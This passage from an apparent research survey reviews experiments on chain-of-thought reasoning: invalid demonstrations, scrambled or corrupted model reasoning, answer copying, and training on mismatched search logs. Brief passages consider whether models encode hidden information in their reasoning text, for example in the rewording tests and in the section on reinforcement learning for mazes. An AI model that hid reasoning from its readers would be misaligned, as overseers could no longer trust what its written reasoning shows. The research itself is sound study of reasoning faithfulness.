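| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
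| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-002 scored nine points lower with invalid demonstrations than with valid ones. Compared with answer-only demonstrations, valid reasoning added 33.1 points and invalid reasoning added 24.1, or 73% as much. The figure was 76% for PaLM and 92% for text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues describe the nine-point drop as keeping over 80% of the performance, but that includes performance that doesn't depend on reasoning.

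Validity still mattered for text-davinci-002. On 196 questions, only one of the two kinds of demonstration led to the right answer. The valid ones succeeded on 134 of these and the invalid ones on 62, a clear advantage of more than two to one. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the 62 as a sign that validity is not strongly connected to the quality of the model's output.

Relevance and order mattered much more in the first three models. Part of the loss from irrelevant demonstrations may come from their final answers, since 21 is the wrong answer to the question about Leah. But text-davinci-002 scored only 32.8% when the demonstrations kept the original numbers and answers but changed the story, so irrelevant wording did harm by itself. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require several facts, invalid reasoning also hurt this model less than irrelevant reasoning did.

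None of the changes to the worked examples lowered Flan-PaLM's score on GSM8K. Its developers had already trained it to write out reasoning on arithmetic, so it had little left to learn from the examples.

### What the model wrote afterwards

Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning that text-davinci-002 wrote. Its reasoning after invalid demonstrations looked like its reasoning after valid ones. When the final answer was correct, the steps leading to it were almost always valid.

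They also checked how many of the intermediate numbers in GSM8K's solutions appeared in the model's reasoning, leaving out numbers already in the question. The share was 43.9% after valid demonstrations, 39.8% after invalid ones and only 9.6% after irrelevant ones. In 15 of the 20 replies they read from the irrelevant condition, the model's reasoning was irrelevant to the question, often turning to stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. When the demonstrations had their sentences out of order, 14 of 20 replies did too.

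The model therefore wrote irrelevant or disordered text when the demonstrations contained it, but it didn't copy their bad logic. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to solve such problems in pretraining, and that the demonstrations mainly showed what the output should look like.

The faulty steps in the prompt were about Leah's chocolates, and the model didn't need the 10 or the 45 to solve the next problem. It solved that problem with its own steps, which were mostly valid when it succeeded. The result is therefore compatible with the model depending entirely on the content of its own reasoning, and gives no particular support to the idea that extra tokens help only by adding computation.

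Testing whether a model's own reasoning has to be sound requires changing that reasoning, as Zhu and colleagues did when they altered a carry. Such tests have their own difficulties. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), for example, small models mostly followed whatever answer the last line of the supplied reasoning stated, even when the earlier steps pointed to a different one. Finetuning a model on mismatched reasoning is a different kind of test because it changes the model's weights and not just its prompt.

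### Wrong sums and wrong sports

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, put factual errors into the demonstrations for four tasks and tested the altered prompts mainly on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. One error was "5 + 3 = 7", and another gave the date two days after 2 February as 6 February. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Answer only | Correct reasoning | Reasoning with errors |
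|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Working out dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 |

The errors made little difference on the first three tasks, but on the last they pushed accuracy slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. In this task, the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. This one is plausible because Murray plays basketball and the phrase belongs to basketball. The faulty demonstrations named the wrong sport, such as soccer. This obscures the rule that links the reasoning to the answer, whereas a demonstration with a wrong sum still shows that the model should add. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers as a result.

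Other changes to the demonstrations fit the finding that relevance matters. On GSM8K, accuracy was 16.6% when the reasoning described different people and objects from the question, such as Teddy's cookies instead of Shawn's toys. The model then sometimes wrote about the wrong objects in its own replies, such as sweaters when the question was about apples. With only equations in the demonstrations, it scored 10.0%, no better than with answers alone. Replacing the numbers with Greek letters in both the questions and the reasoning barely changed accuracy (25.7%).

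Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the demonstrated steps show a model what to put in its output more than they teach it how to solve a task. They compared the models' final answers across prompts and read samples of the reasoning, but they don't report how often the reasoning was valid.

### A test on harder tasks

Critics objected that this evidence came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three invalid demonstrations for each task, all ending in the correct answer, and tested them on Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code.

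One demonstration uses the false rule that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, so it reduces "not not True" to "not True". It reaches the right answer only because it applies this rule twice. A model that followed the rule would get the expression "not not True" wrong.

On average across the tasks, valid demonstrations did best, invalid ones did nearly as well, and both beat answer-only demonstrations. Results varied widely by task, and neither valid nor invalid reasoning was always better. Schaeffer and colleagues also found logical errors in the published demonstrations for at least three of the tasks. One demonstration gave −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183. Earlier researchers had therefore measured the benefit of supposedly correct reasoning with demonstrations that were partly wrong.

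Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt isn't the main cause of the gains, and their results support this for Codex. They also say there is "questionable evidence" that the gains come from logical reasoning skills. Their experiment can't support that claim, because they scored only the final answers and report no check of the text Codex wrote before them. Codex may have reasoned validly after invalid demonstrations, as text-davinci-002 did.

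### When bad demonstrations do harm

Bad demonstrations can also remove the whole benefit. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted extra statements into otherwise correct demonstrations without changing their final answers. Some were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the Earth's oceans, and others were relevant but wrong.

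One of their tasks was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column that totals 13 leaves 4 and carries 1. A typical wrong statement was "5 + 9 = 14", which uses a digit that base 9 doesn't have. In the condition with the most insertions, about six of the 14 statements in each demonstration were inserted. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent, with three demonstrations except in the first column.

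| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Turning commands into actions | 8.8 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 28.3 |

On both addition tasks, demonstrations with many wrong statements were worse than none, and adding more of them didn't help. Accuracy in base 9 fell from 11.3% with one such demonstration to 5.7% with five, while with clean demonstrations it rose from 24.8% to 50.5%. Wrong statements also hurt stronger models. Gemini-Pro scored 88.0% in base 9 with clean demonstrations and about 21% when they contained a moderate number of wrong statements.

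Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results. GPT-3.5 could rarely add in base 9 without help, so clean demonstrations seem to have taught it a procedure, and errors in them could interfere with that learning. In school arithmetic, a model can fall back on what it learned in training. Cui, He and colleagues (2024) report a theoretical result consistent with this explanation in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*. They study a highly simplified one-layer transformer that can infer the rule only from the demonstrations, because the rule changes with every prompt. They show that the model is more sensitive to random errors in the demonstrations' intermediate steps than to errors in their final answers.

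But wrong statements also lowered accuracy on family relations, where GPT-3.5 scored 40% without any demonstrations. Another possibility is that the model imitated the demonstrations by inserting stray steps of its own, which disrupted its calculation. Zhou and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also swapped the reasoning between demonstrations, so each question was paired with the steps for another. In base 9 addition, this reduced accuracy from 46.4% to 34.5%, a smaller loss than wrong statements caused. The swapped steps didn't fit their questions but still showed how to add in base 9, so relevance to the task may matter more than relevance to the particular question.

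Wrong examples can be useful when the model also sees correct ones. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) proposes demonstrations that contain both valid and invalid reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues tried a contrastive method that added one clean demonstration, GPT-3.5's accuracy in base 9 with the most wrong statements rose from 6.0% to 30.7%. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025), models that saw wrong answers beside right ones did better on average without explanations of the mistakes than with them. Human raters scored the text these models wrote without seeing explanations as highly as text from models that had seen them.

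### Do demonstrations still matter?

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that demonstrations no longer improved maths reasoning in fairly strong open models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. A common grading script took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it marked correct replies wrong if they didn't end in the expected format. Some earlier gains came from demonstrations showing models that format. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the script, the stronger models did about as well or better without demonstrations. Weaker or older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from them.

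They also replaced half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most cases, the Qwen2.5 models lost little accuracy. But every prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, which served one of the purposes that demonstrations had served in 2022.

Cheng and colleagues argue that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, but their error counts suggest that demonstrations have some influence. LLaMA3.1-8B had nearly the same accuracy with eight demonstrations as with none. It got 91 questions wrong in both conditions, 92 only without demonstrations and 91 only with them, so the demonstrations, or at least the longer prompt, evidently changed many individual answers.

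Reasoning models can even do worse with correct demonstrations. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models DeepSeek-R1's solutions to similar problems. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. In one case, the demonstration problem ruled out choosing neighbouring pairs. The new problem ruled out only three chosen chairs in a row, but the model applied the stricter rule. Accuracy partly recovered when the experimenters let the model reason with the demonstration present, then removed the demonstration before the final answer. The models were clearly using the demonstrations, and copying content that didn't fit caused the harm.

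No one appears to have published a repeat of the invalid-demonstration experiments on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so the results cover only models from 2022 and 2023. The closest recent evidence is about irrelevant context in general. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most about two points, although individual answers still flipped.

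## Corrupting, rewording and scrambling a model's own reasoning

A model shown bad demonstrations can still write sound reasoning of its own. To test whether it needs that reasoning, experimenters alter a solution the model has written, put the altered version back after the question, and check whether the answer changes.

### Answering at once or continuing to write

After the edit, the experimenters can make the model answer immediately or let it continue reasoning. If the edited text gives tungsten's atomic number as 73, a model that must answer immediately can't write a correction. A model that can continue may write "wait, tungsten is 74" and still reach the correct answer, 80. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) studies this kind of recovery by starting the model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought and letting the model continue.

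Results can depend heavily on whether a model must answer immediately or can write more first. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) deleted all the reasoning that models had written for problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition. When the models could write freely, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the problems and OLMo-3.1-32B solved 28%, because they could work the problems out again. When the reply had to begin with "Thus, the answer is", both scored zero. With the reasoning intact, accuracy was nearly the same either way. A model that seems to tolerate damaged reasoning may therefore have replaced it with new reasoning, so most scrambling experiments force an immediate answer.

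### Cutting, mistakes and rewording

Lanham and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in 2023, using the same assistant model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks as in their test with ellipses. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences. When they cut it off and forced an answer, the answer changed in more than 60% of cases on AQuA, the algebra problems, but in fewer than 10% on three easier sets of science questions. On AQuA, the model rarely settled on its final answer before the last two sentences.

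For the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the assistant's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one problem, the correct answer is 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Each test's score in the table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the experimenters made the edit.

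| Task | Text cut off | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (choose the next sentence) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC, harder part (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
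| ARC, easier part (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Reasoning can change many answers with little gain in accuracy, as it did on LogiQA, where accuracy rose by only one point. The mistake scores also probably overstate the effect of the mistakes somewhat, because the model sampled new text after each one, and resampling alone might sometimes have changed the answer. A low score is ambiguous too, since the model may have either ignored the mistake or corrected it.

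On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suspect that larger models rely less on the written reasoning when they can already answer without it.

In the third test, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the opening sentences of the assistant's reasoning without seeing the question, then let the assistant finish the reasoning. Unlike filler, which removes both wording and meaning, rewording keeps the meaning and removes only signals in the exact phrasing, such as "thus" in place of "so". Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every task.

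They reworded only the opening because the ending nearly always states the answer. The result is evidence against a hidden code in the opening sentences, but a code in the ending would have survived because the assistant wrote that part in its own words. As with the filler test, most of the evidence comes from AQuA, the only task where the reasoning had helped much.

### Scrambling lines, words and tokens

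Chen and colleagues also scrambled the reasoning that models had written, then forced an immediate answer. They used AIME, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and CodeElo (competitive programming problems). Each cell gives accuracy in percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, in that order.

| Reasoning text | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 / 91 / 89 | 56 / 50 / 63 | 58 / 71 / 79 |
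| Lines shuffled | 78 / 91 / 90 | 46 / 43 / 61 | 56 / 71 / 79 |
| Words shuffled | 78 / 62 / 90 | 0 / 31 / 27 | 48 / 56 / 70 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1 / 3 / 16 | 13 / 27 / 21 | 27 / 44 / 56 |
| None | 0 / 4 / 0 | 8 / 22 / 0 | 36 / 44 / 47 |

Shuffling the lines made no measurable difference on AIME, and two of the models did as well even with all the words shuffled. The paper's abstract says that shuffling lines generally lowers scores by less than half a point, but on CodeElo it lowered them by 2.5 to 9.6 points. CodeElo requires the model to write a whole program after the reasoning, and a draft program with its lines out of order is little help. OLMo did worse on code with shuffled words than with no reasoning.

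Shuffling tokens, which also breaks up longer words and numbers, removed most or all of the benefit on AIME. He and colleagues found much the same in four other open reasoning models on AIME and MATH-500. Shuffling sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling tokens reduced it to the level seen with an empty text. The correct answer remained intact in 33% to 45% of the token-shuffled texts, but the models mostly couldn't identify it. They argue that reordering the tokens is serial work, which a single forward pass can't do. But the models may just as well have failed because shuffled word fragments are unlike their normal input.

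Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested how much word order matters in reasoning written by a Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 model. They split the reasoning into short blocks of words, shuffled the blocks, and gave the result to the same model or another one to answer from. With three-word blocks, "74 + 6 = 80" becomes "74 + 6" and "= 80", which can end up far apart. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of their eight pairings of models.

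| Reasoning text | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | MedQA (medical exams) | MATH-Hard (open-ended maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 74.1 | 12.0 |
| Single words shuffled | 66.3 | 83.6 | 33.3 |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 75.9 | 86.6 | 57.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 79.2 | 87.5 | 68.8 |
| Intact | 79.7 | 87.7 | 70.7 |

Reasoning scrambled in three-word blocks kept 87% of its benefit on MMLU-Pro and 78% on MATH-Hard. Wang and Wei conclude that a finished piece of reasoning helps mainly through its words and which words are near each other, and hardly at all through the order of its steps. The models needed much longer intact blocks when the experimenters scrambled the question instead, so the result isn't simply due to skill at reading scrambled text.

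Wang and Wei also replaced the reasoning with Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic, which gave almost no gain. The passages added about as many extra positions as the reasoning did and contained plenty of relevant vocabulary. So the benefit here came from something more specific to the problem, and added computation alone can't easily explain that.

### Copying a stated answer

Finished reasoning usually contains the answer, so a model can give that answer without following the steps. He et al. kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024 and forced the model to answer from it. With the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the text, accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%. The correct answer already appeared in the kept text for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems.

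Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by masking parts of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on AIME 2025. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the experimenters masked | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| The correct answer, wherever it appeared | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| All letters and the correct answer | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| All digits | 0.0 | 0.0 |

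The stated answer matters, but the model can often manage without it. In those cases, it may have very little left to work out. One problem asks for the sum of certain number bases, and the reasoning finds that these are 21 and 49, then writes "21+49 = 70". With every 70 masked, the text still shows "21+49", so the model only has to add two numbers. Masking all digits removes the answer and anything that could help to rebuild it, so the zero result is unsurprising. Wang and Reid's placeholders for numbers raise the same difficulty.

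The order of the lines also matters more when the model has no easier way to get the answer. Shuffling the lines lowers the score by 16 points when both the letters and the answer are masked, compared with at most 5.4 points when the answer is visible.

Copying is strongest in small models. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) edited the numbers in the reasoning of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using GSM8K school maths problems they had already solved. Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the right answer every time when all the intermediate numbers were wrong but the final answer was right. When the steps were right but the final answer was replaced with a wrong number, it was correct only 8% of the time. Cutting the text off just before the answer raised that to 40%, compared with 11% for no reasoning. The correct steps therefore helped the model, but only when there was no final number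 to copy.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia) shows that stating the answer at the end of a solution can distort a study of which steps matter. The experiments mostly use GSM8K's own worked solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 points when the answer line was removed. On another set of problems, whose solutions don't restate the answer at the end, corrupting the first third lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%. An experimenter who looked only at GSM8K would conclude that the last steps matter most, when much of the effect came from where the answer was written.

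Larger models seem to rely more on the steps. When the steps were right but the last line gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong answer in all 200 cases, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30% of cases and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%. Qwen2.5-32B was right 94% of the time despite the wrong line, compared with 30% when given only the question, so it must have been using the steps. Liu found far less copying in Qwen2.5-7B, about 10%, but in that test the correct answer still appeared in the text before the wrong number. Garcia had also worded the wrong answer line more strongly for this model.

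Copying explains less on exam questions. When Wang and Wei removed every sentence that declared an answer, accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by at most half a point. They also replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, and the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. But an explanation can point to one option without naming it, and they report these checks only for multiple-choice questions.

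### What a fair scrambling test would hold fixed

Shuffling the lines of finished reasoning tests only how a model reads them. Even if the model can read the lines in any order, it may have needed each one to write the next. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a list of four rotations of an object and asked for its final orientation. The model was right 62% of the time after reasoning, and at most 3% of the time when they replaced the finished reasoning with filler of the same length. So a model's tolerance of shuffled lines is no evidence that it could have answered without writing them.

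A fair comparison would keep the same words, numbers and length in both versions, and force an immediate answer after each. It would also either remove the stated answer from both or leave it in the same place. Controlling for the stated answer matters a good deal in small models. When Liu shuffled the other steps but kept the answer at the end, Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered 99% of the accuracy it had lost under full shuffling, and Llama 3.2 1B recovered 93%.

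Controlling for unfamiliar text is harder. Garcia at first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", and Qwen2.5-7B then gave its answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence avoided this, but accuracy was still less than half that with the answer line. One possible control is to take sound reasoning from a different problem and scramble it in the same way. Both texts would be equally unfamiliar to the model, so any advantage for the scrambled text from the right problem would have to come from its content.

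The task also has to depend on the order. Suppose the reasoning finds that one box holds 74 coins and another holds 6. A model can compute the total from the scrambled text without matching the numbers to the boxes, but it can't work out how many coins are in the first box. Liu's results fit this. On GSM8K, the small models kept 68–87% of the benefit of reasoning when whole steps were shuffled. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, Llama kept only 7% of its above-chance accuracy and Qwen 46%. Liu's account of copying predicts such a drop, because the tracking task has no number to copy, but Liu notes that the task also differs from GSM8K in other ways. Another difference is that the order of the steps in the tracking task shows which swap came last.

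Accuracy can hide smaller effects, since a model may become less sure of an answer and still give it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a finer measure, which compares the log-probability of the original answer after the intact reasoning and after random reorderings of its steps. The method uses the difference as a training reward, on the view that a larger drop means the reasoning influences the answer more. But reordering can also move a stated answer away from the end of the reasoning, so unless experimenters remove that statement first, part of the drop may occur because the answer is harder to copy.

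## Training on corrupted or mismatched reasoning

A model that performs well despite scrambled reasoning in its prompt may still have needed correct reasoning in training. To test this, researchers corrupt the reasoning in the training text and compare the resulting model with one trained on correct reasoning and one trained on answers alone.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. They trained some of the models on reasoning that belonged to other mazes. Those models did about as well as the ones trained on the correct reasoning, and sometimes much better.

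### A search log that a program can check

Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid of free cells and walls. The model has to give a series of moves from a start cell to a goal cell. The reasoning text is a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving the maze.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps left, which is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It next explores from the open cell with the lowest total.

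Suppose the start is (1, 3), with walls to its left and below it, and the goal is (2, 5). The log might begin:

- close 1 3 c0 c3
- create 1 4 c1 c2
- create 2 3 c1 c2
- close 1 4 c1 c2

The second line adds cell (1, 4) to the open list. The cell is one step from the start and at least two from the goal. The fourth line moves it to the closed list, and the search continues from there.

A program can check such a log by replaying it line by line with its own open and closed lists. It marks the log invalid if even one line among thousands is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The log also has to reach the goal, and its path has to match the one the model gives as its answer.

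### Logs from the wrong maze

The main experiment used 500,000 mazes with correct paths. One model trained on the paths alone. A second also trained on a log of the search through each maze. A third trained on the paths with the logs shuffled, so that each maze was paired with the log from a different maze. The second and third models learned to write a log before giving a path.

Valmeekam and colleagues compared correct and swapped logs using mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, then repeated the comparison using mazes with randomly scattered walls. They tested every model on five kinds of maze. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

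| Training mazes and text | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Drunkard's walk (caves) | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct logs | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped logs | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

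Training on swapped logs raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct logs did. None of the logs generated by the models trained on swapped logs was valid. These logs usually closed a cell that wasn't on the open list or entered a wall, as a log from a different maze would.

The largest gaps are in the last two rows. On caves, which neither model had seen in training, the model trained on swapped logs scored 95.4% and the one trained on correct logs scored 62.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that training on swapped logs generalises better, but the gap was just as wide on the familiar scattered-wall mazes. A second pair of models with different starting weights scored 87.8% and 66.3% on caves, so the gap there isn't a fluke of one run. There is no paths-only model for scattered walls, so the table doesn't show how much either kind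 of log added there.

Models trained on correct logs may do worse because correct logs are harder to write. To write one, a model has to track its open list over thousands of tokens, while a swapped log only has to look plausible. Across the five test sets, the scattered-wall model trained on correct logs produced malformed logs in 31% of its replies, compared with 4% for the swapped model. Most of the correct-log model's malformed logs came with wrong paths, since only about 6% of its replies combined a correct path with an invalid log. A model that takes its path from the log will fail when the log is malformed, so the correct-log model could score lower because it uses the log's content.

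The swapped models show that a log can help without describing the maze. A model trained on correct logs may still use the content of its log. On Wilson mazes, more than 97% of that model's correct paths came after a valid log. To learn whether the log affected the path, an experimenter would have to change a line partway through and see whether the path changed, as Zhu and colleagues did with written carries.

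### Mixed logs and reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped logs, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the logs swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but models trained only on swapped logs did at least as well as those trained only on correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

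The dip is hard to explain if models don't use their logs, because every mixture had the same mazes and paths. A model that often sees correct logs may learn to rely on them, and then make mistakes when it writes one that doesn't match the maze. Or a mixture may just be harder to learn.

They then applied reinforcement learning to the models trained on 500,000 mazes, rewarding correct paths whatever the log contained. The table gives each model's results on the kind of maze it was trained on, before and after reinforcement learning.

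| Training mazes and logs | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Scattered walls, correct logs | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Scattered walls, swapped logs | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Validity dropped sharply only in the third row. In that row, the share of all replies with valid logs, averaged over the five kinds of maze, fell only from 40% to 33%, so most of the drop in validity comes from newly correct paths that followed invalid logs. The reward did not favor valid logs.

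It did favor any use of the tokens that raised accuracy. The checker tests only the meaning a reader would take from the tokens, so it would miss information encoded in another way. A swapped model that reaches 99.5% might be encoding useful information about its maze in a log that still looks like a search through a different maze, but the experiment doesn't test for this.

### Log length and difficulty

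Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes to test the common assumption that longer reasoning indicates a harder problem. They measured each maze's difficulty by the length of A*'s log and compared it with the length of the model's log. Across all test mazes, the Pearson correlation for the Wilson model, which measures how closely the two lengths follow a straight line, was 0.008. The rank correlation, which measures only whether harder mazes tended to get longer logs, was 0.41.

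These averages combine very different results. On Wilson mazes the rank correlation was 0.98, so harder mazes almost always got longer logs. On scattered-wall mazes, which this model had never seen, it was 0.02. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion paper, also tests the Wilson model on 100 grids with no maze. The model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. It seems to have learned how long A* logs are for one kind of maze, and outside that kind a long log is a better sign of unfamiliarity than of difficulty.

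### The swap in a pretrained model and in school maths

The gain from swapped logs did not appear in Qwen3-8B, the one pretrained model that Valmeekam and colleagues tested. They finetuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the logs written in English. The table again gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Finetuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
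| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct logs | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped logs | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call this largely consistent with their main result, because finetuning on swapped logs led to far higher accuracy than no finetuning. But finetuning on paths alone led to even higher accuracy on four of the five kinds of maze. Correct logs led to higher accuracy than swapped ones on all five, by 23 points on depth-first mazes. The model's pretraining data may have included maze problems, which would leave less for it to learn from any log.

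Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the swap on synthetic school maths in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which shares some authors with the maze study. In each problem, the model must find a quantity that depends on others through a chain of sums and products. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. In one version, they kept the right steps but scrambled all the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

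| Operations | Correct steps | First 30% scrambled | Swapped steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 95.4 | 36.6 | 58.2 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 74.9 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 (longer than in training) | 83.3 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |

On short problems, neither swapping the steps nor removing them appears to hurt accuracy much. Over the whole training range, the swapped model scored 81.7% and the model without steps scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text lowered accuracy slightly. On long problems, only text about the right problem helped, but it didn't have to be fully readable. The partly scrambled steps never passed the checker, yet they tripled accuracy at 15 operations. The scrambled part kept the problem's names and numbers, and the later steps were intact.

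Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer maths problems need more serial computation, whereas an unfamiliar maze only has a different layout on the same grid. This explanation fits the theory of written steps and may account for why training on swapped text fails on long problems. It doesn't explain why swapped text was worse than no text in maths but added 73 points in mazes.

Their model trained on correct steps also wrote invalid ones as problems grew longer. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid derivation. In about half of these cases, a step used the wrong quantity. Usually that quantity or the step's result happened to have the right value, or the model later multiplied the wrong result by zero. In most cases, the answer was correct because the error did not affect it, as one would expect if the model was using the numbers it wrote.

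### Question answering with the wrong facts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, finetuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. The reasoning text named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. In the incorrect version, both the type and the fact were wrong, but the answer was right. The table gives accuracy in percent.

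| Model and questions | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping events | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, overlapping events | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, overlapping events | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
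| Llama 3.2 1B, simple stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect reasoning sometimes works better than training on correct reasoning, and Bhambri and colleagues suspect that this is because models learn the structure of the text while ignoring its meaning. But in most of the results, neither kind of reasoning clearly beats training on answers alone, so there is little benefit to explain. The exception is Qwen on web searches, where correct reasoning helped more than incorrect reasoning.

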